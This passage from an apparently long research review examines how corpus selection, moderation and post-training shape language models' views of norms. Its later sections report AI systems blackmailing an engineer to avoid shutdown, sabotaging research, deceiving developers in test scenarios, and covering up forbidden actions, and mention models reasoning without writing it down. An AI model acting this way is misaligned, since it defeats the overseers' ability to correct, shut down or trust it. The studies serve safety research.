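Each correlation is based on only eight policy issues, so it has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant. The 95% interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues also aren't independent, since people who want more welfare spending tend to want more environmental protection.

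A model's scores can correlate strongly with its corpus's scores even if the model has learned only which policies the left likes, and nothing about how strongly the corpus leans on each issue. Such a model might score 0.5 on four policies the left supports, −0.5 on three it opposes, and 0 on law and order. If its corpus scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on the first four, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 on the next three, and 0.1 on law and order, the correlation is 0.93.

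The stances in the corpora are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo's views would therefore match Falcon's corpus almost as well as its own, so the study can't show that either model got its views from its own training data. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, not a cause.

The developers chose different sources and filters, yet the balance of opinion leaned the same way in every corpus on every issue. Curation did affect how strongly it leaned. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers describe as the least curated, differed significantly from OLMo's two pretraining corpora on foreign policy and economic policy. But curation apparently changes political direction much less than it changes dialect. FineWeb-Edu's strict filter cut the share of African American Language about thirtyfold.

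If people keep quiet, or moderators delete their posts, before any crawler arrives, every corpus has the same gap and comparing corpora won't reveal it. Such comparisons therefore can't show that selection in general matters little.

The comparison across training stages covers only OLMo 3. Its stances pointed in the same direction at every stage, though the base model's were weaker. About 2.5% of post-training documents were political, compared with 5.4% in pretraining corpora, but the political content in post-training was more one-sided. The correlation between data and model rose only slightly, from 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model to 0.96 after training on example answers, and was 0.93 after training on preferences. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the match between data and model forms during pretraining.

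That may be right, but correlation is a poor way to check. If post-training doubled the strength of every stance, the correlation would not change. The post-training data also leaned the same way as the pretraining data, so post-training could have had a large effect without reducing the correlation.

### The same model, different communities

Continued pretraining gives better evidence of cause, as it did when Waight and colleagues trained Llama on scripted Chinese news. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. Three came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets, and three from Reddit communities with the same leanings or no political focus. The researchers removed hateful posts beforehand, so any differences would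 have to come from ordinary partisan text.

The study measured the models' political leanings with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives scores from −10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale. For RoBERTa, it used the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" filling the blank. Training on left-wing Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal).

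That shift was unusually large. On average, the Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news collections by 0.64. The news collections changed its economic score more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Training on more text for longer did not push the model towards the ends of the scale, which suggests that a modest amount of new text can't easily overwrite what a model learned earlier.

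Feng and colleagues also tested which remarks the models classed as hateful, which is closer to an everyday norm. The model trained on left-wing Reddit recognised hate speech against Black people better than the one trained on right-wing Reddit (89.8 compared with 88.0), but was worse at recognising it against white people (85.1 compared with 86.9). The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, as did the headline classifiers built on Chinese encyclopaedias.

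In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by committed Republicans and another on the same number by committed Democrats. After the prompt "Dr. Fauci is a", the probability of "hero" was 10.4% in the Democratic model and 2.1% in the Republican model, where the probability of "liar" was 3.0%.

Jiang and colleagues ran a fuller test on 30 public figures and groups that American voters had rated in a survey. Each model wrote 1,000 continuations of a prompt such as "Joe Biden is the". Software scored each continuation as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive), and the average was the community's stance. If 500 continuations were positive, 200 neutral and 300 negative, the stance would be 0.2. In 97% of cases, this method correctly predicted which party's voters liked the person or group more. Wording mattered here too, as accuracy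 fell to 85% when the prompt was only the name.

The models may have added little to what the tweets already showed. Searching for a person's surname or a group's name and averaging the sentiment of the matching tweets was right 93% of the time. For one of the prompts, between 65% and 70% of the tweets the models wrote were copies of tweets in their training data. The results are good evidence that a model can reproduce a community's expressed opinions, but weaker evidence that it has learned a norm it could apply to a new situation.

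In both experiments, the texts also differed in more than opinion. Left-wing and right-wing communities discuss different subjects and have different members, and neither experiment used texts matched on subject or membership.

### Models trained on the past

Historical text provides a sharper contrast. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It also describes a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training computation, but trained on web pages. talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The developers compared the two models on language, numeracy and general knowledge, and nobody seems to have used the pair to compare norms yet.

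Talkie and its twin differ in more than the year of their training data. Talkie learned from books, newspapers, patents and court cases, whereas the twin learned from the web, where people also chat, complain and confess. A book printed in 1920 had first passed an editor and often a nervous publisher. Talkie also reflects who got into print. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports how 70 separate runs of Talkie answered questions about their profession, age and home. The personas they described were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with answers such as "Physician", "Journalist" and "Gentleman", so they did not represent the population of 1930.

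Talkie's conversational version has a further bias towards injunctive norms, because its developers trained it partly on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. An etiquette manual explains how guests should behave at dinner. A rule against picking one's teeth suggests that some guests did so, but not how many. The developers also introduced modern influence by using Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Their date filter missed some later text as well, and Talkie contains a little information about the Second World War.

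Yakura and colleagues had Talkie and GPT-5.5 judge situations adapted from old opinion polls, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. They randomly assigned 240 people to talk to one of the models and predict its verdicts. Before and after the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

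The two models gave noticeably different impressions of morality, but they differ in size, style and post-training as well as in training data. The researchers also stress that Talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed. Participants may have become more accurate about the past, or they may only have learned what publishers printed at the time.

Other projects could help narrow the comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of pre-1918 Polish, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Comparing these models with each other would at least keep the architecture the same. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) reduced modern influence by restricting their model's post-training answers to words found in the historical sources.

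### Does a skewed corpus change only the defaults?

A large model might learn the norms of each community separately. If so, a skewed corpus would affect what the model assumes when nobody specifies a community, but it could still describe any particular community correctly. In symbols, the default estimate for behaviour $b$ is

$$P(b)=\sum_c w_c\,P(b\mid c),$$

where $w_c$ is the share of the corpus that comes from community $c$. On this view, filters change the weights $w_c$ and leave the community's own norm, $P(b\mid c)$, alone.

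Suppose that 30% of posts about work on anonymous forums mention faking a sick day, compared with 5% of posts under real names. If anonymous posts make up a tenth of the corpus, the model's default rate, when the prompt doesn't specify a type of forum, is 7.5%. A filter that drops half of the anonymous posts at random lowers this to 6.3%. If a user asks specifically about anonymous forums, the rate should still be 30%.

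The objection fails when the selection happens inside a community. If moderators delete half of the confessions on the forum and nothing else, the share of confessions there falls from 30% to about 18%. Better prompts can't recover the missing confessions, because the model has learned an inaccurate picture of the forum. Self-censorship has the same effect. The objection therefore applies more to developers' filters that drop whole sites than to monitoring.

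It also assumes that models can express a community's norms when asked. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this by giving GPT-3, without extra training on tweets, prompts that began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". With the best wording, it predicted the parties' preferences 93% of the time, as accurately as searching the tweets, but its accuracy was only 83% with other wordings.

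Tone seems harder to reproduce than opinion. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the emotions in real tweets about Covid-19 and abortion with those in tweets written by 36 models. By default, nearly all the models were further from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other. Asking for a liberal or conservative viewpoint brought most assistants closer to the target group on Covid-19, but a gap remained. Base models hardly changed when asked, although better prompts might have worked.

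Khan and colleagues got worse results when they asked models to answer surveys as people from particular countries. Even with software-optimised prompts, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Part of this gap may come from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which tend to be close together.

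Models can also exaggerate a group's norms when asked to imitate it. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, finds that reasoning models overstate how far historical writing departs from today's social norms. For example, they may make female characters too pious. Such a model has learned that norms differed without learning how large the difference was.

*VASTU*, the Reddit test by Goyal and colleagues, tests whether models can recognise what a particular community values. It uses comments from 15 subreddits. Half of the comments scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half scored below the 70th percentile. It reports results as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random unpopular one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

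| Model | Comment only | With the community's description | With the preceding comment too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on the communities | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Describing the community barely helped the prompted models. A much smaller model trained on the communities' own comments did better than GPT-4o, and the best specialised classifier reached 0.74. GPT-4o often wrongly rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only insiders would understand. These results are evidence against the idea that a large model has already learned every community's norms and only needs to be told which to use.

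This evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest, however. They report that models with simple prompts missed over 80% of the valued comments. But the simplest prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, when half of the test comments were in that group. A model that followed the 5% figure would answer "no" most of the time and miss many popular comments, even if it had learned the community's norms well. The prompted models also gave yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, which can lower their AUROC compared with the classifiers'.

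Local knowledge made little difference to the best classifier, which scored 0.74 when trained separately on each subreddit and 0.73 when trained on all 15 together. Votes also depend on timing and on where a comment appears in a thread, so even someone who knew the community's norms perfectly would score well below 1. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and current models may do better than GPT-4o.

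### Designs that could isolate monitoring

The most direct design would use comments that somebody saved before moderators removed any, as Park and colleagues' data collectors did. Researchers could start with one base model and make three copies:

- one with continued pretraining on all the comments
- one with the removed comments taken out
- one with the same number of other comments taken out, matched by topic and length

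The language, period and nearly all the writers would be the same in each copy. If the model trained on the second copy predicted more polite behaviour than the model trained on the third, the difference would come from the content of the removed comments, not merely from the loss of text. The researchers should repeat the training several times with different random starting points, because two runs on identical text can give different answers. The tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues shows why the copies need to be matched, since much of the apparent effect of popularity on safety came from tweet length.

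Isolating self-censorship is harder, because nobody has a record of what people decided not to write. Researchers could create one by asking several thousand employees to describe an ordinary working week, and telling a randomly chosen half that their managers will read the descriptions. Random assignment would balance age, occupation and temperament between the groups. The researchers could then train one model on each set of descriptions. If the employer had reliable records of lateness, and the employees consented to their use, the researchers could check which model estimated lateness more accurately.

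Events that suddenly increase monitoring are a cheaper alternative. Feng and colleagues divided their collections at the date of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and most of the models trained on later text ended up further from the political centre. A comparison like this can't separate one event from everything else that changed. Adding a group that the event did not affect would help. Researchers could train four models on Hong Kong and control tweets from before and after the security law, matched by topic, and calculate

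$$\text{effect} = (\text{HK}_{\text{after}}-\text{HK}_{\text{before}})-(\text{control}_{\text{after}}-\text{control}_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose the Hong Kong models' estimate of how many people dodge fares falls from 30% to 18%, while the control models' estimate falls from 28% to 25%. The estimated effect is −12 − (−3), or −9 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because of the protests in Hong Kong.

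Researchers could also train models on Polish texts from the same years but under different censors, if the texts in a corpus like that of *Wieszcz-XIX* can be sorted by place of publication. Before 1918 Russia, Germany and Austria each ruled part of Poland, and for decades Austria allowed the Polish press more freedom than Russia did. Warsaw, under Russia, and Kraków, under Austria, differed in other ways, but Russia loosened its censorship after the revolution of 1905. If models trained on Warsaw's press became more like those trained on Kraków's after that date, the change would be hard to explain by language or long-standing regional differences, though the revolution itself would also have changed what people wrote about.

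Yakura and colleagues suggest a related experiment in which two copies of a 1930 model are trained further on text up to 1950, one on the ordinary record and one on a record without the Second World War. They point out that someone would have to write much of the second record, since almost everything from the period mentions the war. Everyday misconduct is easier to remove, because a novel or newspaper usually still makes sense without a paragraph about a petty theft.

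Each of these designs needs questions about both kinds of norm. A model might be asked how many people in a hundred would keep the extra change after a cashier's mistake, and how many would think it wrong. Each question might be asked in dozens of wordings, with the answer options in both orders. The model should also be asked about things that monitoring should not affect, such as how many people eat breakfast. If the estimate for breakfast changes as much as the estimate for dishonesty, the experiment has probably detected the effect of something other than monitoring.

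## Does later training remove what the corpus taught?

Most people only use models that have been through post-training, so a gap in the corpus matters to them only if its effects survive that stage. Suppose self-censorship and moderation lead a base model to estimate that 5% of train passengers dodge the fare, when the true figure is 15%. Post-training might replace this estimate with a more accurate one in every setting. It might only hide the estimate, so that the assistant answers a direct question carefully but still writes train stories in which nearly every passenger has a ticket. Or it might add an error of its own, for instance if raters prefer answers that say passengers are honest.

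### How post-training changes the odds

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step, trains the model on example answers with the same loss as pretraining. The loss normally counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to reproduce the answers, with the users' requests serving as context. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The standard mathematical model of these choices gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$.

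One common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), pushes the model towards answers with a high reward and penalises it for moving away from the fine-tuned version. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to request $x$.

Suppose a user asks how common it is to lie on a CV, and the fine-tuned model is equally likely to answer "very common" or "most people are honest". If raters prefer the reassuring answer 70% of the time, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The model then ends up giving that answer 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 84% with $\beta = 0.5$, and over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. Preference training can therefore make a model give the answer favored by a modest majority almost every time, whereas pretraining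 reproduces the split in the data. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Stances at each stage

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through both steps. They started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and saved copies throughout training. They asked the copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

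The researchers compared two popular fine-tuning datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These shifts match the content of the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was created to teach opinions about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so Llama probably picked up its caution from another company's model.

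The paper concludes that preference training then changes little, which is fair for some topics but not others. The table shows how much three methods changed the probability of a supportive answer when used with UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. DPO and SimPO are alternatives to PPO that don't need a separate model to score answers.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
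| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

A rise of 27 points is larger than the effect of Alpaca on immigration, which the paper presents as evidence that fine-tuning matters.

Still, the researchers plausibly attribute the smaller changes to the popular datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in style. The raters' choices therefore contain little information about values. When Bhatia and colleagues made their own pairs with opposite stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO barely changed it, apparently because its penalty kept the model close to the fine-tuned version. The CV example above assumes that the two answers disagree about how people behave, and such pairs may be rare in practice.

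A few thousand training steps determined what stance a model took, but this doesn't show that they overwrote what the base model had learned about other people. The study measured only the model's default stance. It included no questions about what proportion of people support immigration or how many employ someone illegally, so the base model's expectations about other people could have survived intact. The result is also consistent with OLMo 3's political stances keeping their direction through post-training, because OLMo's post-training data leaned the same way as its corpus.

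### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

A stricter test is to vary the pretraining text and then give every model the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about how AI systems behave. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, including fake news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

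The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Textbook scenarios |
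|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text and on bad behaviour may have had only a weak tendency either way. The good examples had a much clearer effect, which extended to the textbook scenarios.

The filtered model is the most relevant to monitoring. When the researchers removed accounts of AI conduct, many of which described misconduct, the model came to predict better conduct from an AI. Removing people's confessions through moderation would presumably have a similar effect on a model's predictions about people. But the parallel is loose, because the blocklist also removed a lot of neutral discussion of AI, and nobody has repeated the experiment with text about human misconduct.

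All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference pairs. When given an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good AI behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Post-training had narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25, so roughly two thirds of it remained. Similarly, as described earlier in the report, the effect of scripted Chinese news survived instruction training that was mostly in English, and further training only partly repaired models trained on popular tweets.

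After post-training, however, the model that had seen extra bad behaviour chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, much as adding text from 4chan made toxicity easier to suppress. If that is right, one can't predict a finished assistant's behaviour from its corpus by assuming that post-training removes a fixed share of every bias.

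The post-training was also not designed to fix this problem. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results from a test of the same idea. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the synthetic documents, showing either good or bad AI behaviour. A third copy skipped this step. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

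On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On longer tasks where the models worked as agents, the three average scores were indistinguishable. Documents about AI safety may have helped simply by making the subject more prominent, whether the fictional AIs in them behaved well or badly.

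The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge. OpenAI's model was more capable, had different post-training, and was trained on far fewer of the documents than Tice and colleagues' main models. The number of documents probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In a separate comparison of post-trained models, Tice and colleagues found nearly the same benefit from adding 500 million tokens at the end of training (15.2% misaligned choices) as from adding ten times as many throughout (13.2%). More worryingly, both teams' multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the effect because they resemble the documents so closely.

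### When safety training has gaps

Anthropic's researchers reached their view of pretraining by investigating why Claude 4 models, working as agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools. When the model was placed in a dramatic story as an agent, it fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI.

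This is the clearest case for the idea that post-training hides what the corpus taught, but only in familiar situations. In a test that supports this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour belonged to the Claude character and not to the model as a whole. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The result shows that changing a model's expectations about AIs can change how it acts, though it doesn't prove that old science fiction caused the problem.

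The team also compared ways of closing the gap. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour.

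A much smaller dataset did better, with 3 million tokens of conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice. It matched the best result on the blackmail and sabotage tests and produced the model with the best overall audit score, even though giving advice is quite different from acting as an agent. The benefit came mostly from the quality of the reasoning in the answers, more than from the format. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below where it had started.

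Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment, also from Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing on behalf of the team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, Lindsey stated that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is a judgement from experience, not an experiment, but it covers newer models and a wider range of situations than the blackmail tests. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found a few kinds of training that generalise to new situations, but the training they tried first did not.

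Both works concern a model's own behavior rather than what it has learned about people, and training it to behave better gives it no new information about people.

### Skews that post-training may introduce

Assistants sometimes soften material without being asked. For *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. In one example, the model replaced a homophobic slur at the start of a question with "individual". It refused outright in only 232 of about 70,000 cases.

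Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale (formal or polite, informal, derogatory, taboo) without knowing which were which.

| Original sentence | Paraphrase stayed at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Some of the drop is a statistical artefact, because if the linguists are inconsistent, a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But inconsistency would also push sentences at the bottom up, and those rose by only 0.16, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 1.7-level fall.

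Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to post-training. That is plausible, but they tested neither a base model nor human writers. People might also soften an insult when asked to paraphrase it, because many of the alternative wordings are milder. If post-training is the cause, it could distort users' picture of how people talk, since a model's summary of an argument may be much more civil than the argument itself. The distortion could also spread to other models, because developers now train models on text that other models wrote, as in the experiments with synthetic documents above.

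DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer suppresses something in the reasoning. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored at least one article. Twelve requests got an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, or 11%, the reasoning mentioned keywords from the prompt but the answer contained none of them. Neither result occurred with any of 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Elizabeth II.

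The keywords came from the prompt, so their appearance in the reasoning shows only that the model had processed the question, not that it had learned anything about the topic from its corpus. An answer could also drop a keyword by using a synonym. Even if harmless topics lost their keywords at the same 11% rate, a sample of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten.

Qiu and colleagues got better evidence by feeding R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treating its replies as the answers they would expect. Compared with these replies, R1's own answers used words such as "government", "law" and "oversight" less often, and used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, more often. This suggests that at least some of the relevant material was available to R1 and that a later step left it out. The comparison doesn't show whether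 fine-tuning or a separate filter was responsible, and it doesn't rule out an influence from the corpus. The method also depends on models writing down their reasoning, and Lindsey reports that recent models can do more of it without writing it down.

Changes in a model's refusals over time help to separate the effects of the corpus from those of a company's later decisions. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025) repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model, but they changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more passages about Israel. OpenAI is very unlikely to have pretrained GPT-4.1 again to make this change, so the cause was probably a policy or a filter.

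### Are raters and users being watched too?

Post-training relies on judgements from people, many of whom know that someone is checking their work. Companies usually give paid raters written guidelines and compare their choices with those of other raters or with approved answers. In Bell's terms, the employer is an addressee of the ratings, not just an overhearer. A rater who finds a blunt answer more truthful may still choose the polite one if the guidelines seem to favour it.

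This does little harm when a company only wants to know which answers meet its guidelines, but it becomes a problem if the ratings also change what the model says about how people behave. Suppose 40% of raters would privately prefer the reassuring answer about CVs, but 70% choose it when their employer is checking. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model would give the reassuring answer about 2% of the time if trained on the private preferences and over 99.9% of the time if trained on the monitored ones. These figures are hypothetical, and the effect would be much weaker where the paired answers differ only in style, as Bhatia and colleagues found they usually do.

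Many preference datasets now use AI raters. Unlike human raters, they can't lose a job over their ratings, so being monitored doesn't directly affect how they rate. But they may have learned their preferences from people who were being monitored.

Logged conversations are monitored data in a more literal sense. WildChat's users received free access to a chatbot in return for permission to record their conversations, so all of them had been told. People with embarrassing questions may have gone elsewhere or left out details. But fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce only the assistant's replies, so a model trained on WildChat doesn't learn to imitate the users' messages. Any caution among users matters mainly because it changes which subjects the examples cover. If few people ask what to do after lying to a manager, the training data contains few good answers to that question and,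 on Kutasov and colleagues' account, the model is more likely to fall back on what it learned from the corpus.

Feedback buttons raise a different problem, because a click of approval shows only that the user liked the answer, which may still be inaccurate. Someone alone with a chatbot has little reason to fake approval, and the people who shared an account seemed more worried about each other than about the company. But a user who has just admitted to calling in sick for a day at the beach may well prefer to hear that everybody does it. Such feedback could make misconduct look more common than it is, while the guidelines for paid raters tend to make it look less common.

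### Moral judgements and predictions about people

The evidence suggests that later training covers up what pretraining taught a model to say is right, but doesn't completely overwrite it. Fine-tuning can set a model's stated position within a few hundred or thousand steps, and it did so in every base model that Bhatia and colleagues tried. But Tice and colleagues found that differences in pretraining text still affected behaviour after later training, and Claude's conduct got worse when a situation differed from its safety training. OpenAI's results are the main evidence against a lasting influence from pretraining, at least for capable models that go through long training in reasoning. They suggest that the influence of a small collection of documents can fade, but they don't show that the influence of an entire corpus can.

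Post-training doesn't seem to remove what models know about other people's moral views. The models that accurately predicted Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour in Strimling and colleagues' study had all already been through post-training.

There is much less evidence on how post-training affects predictions of what people do, and it suggests that post-training adds error. Shapira and colleagues found that base models usually predict people's choices in multi-round games better than their post-trained versions do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training corrects errors learned from the corpus. In those games, training seems to have moved the models' predictions towards how people ought to play. The experiments described in this section don't settle whether post-training corrects such errors, because they measured stances, tone, refusals or the model's own conduct.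 None of them started with a known gap in a corpus, such as missing accounts of fare dodging, and checked whether the finished assistant still underestimated the behaviour.

Such a gap is likely to survive because general instruction data probably contains few reliable figures on how many people break minor rules. Its examples train a model to write emails, fix code and decline dangerous requests, and can hardly correct an estimate without providing a better one. Later training can improve predictions if it includes records of what people did, as Centaur's training did for choices in psychology experiments. For fare dodging, a developer could use counts from unannounced ticket inspections.
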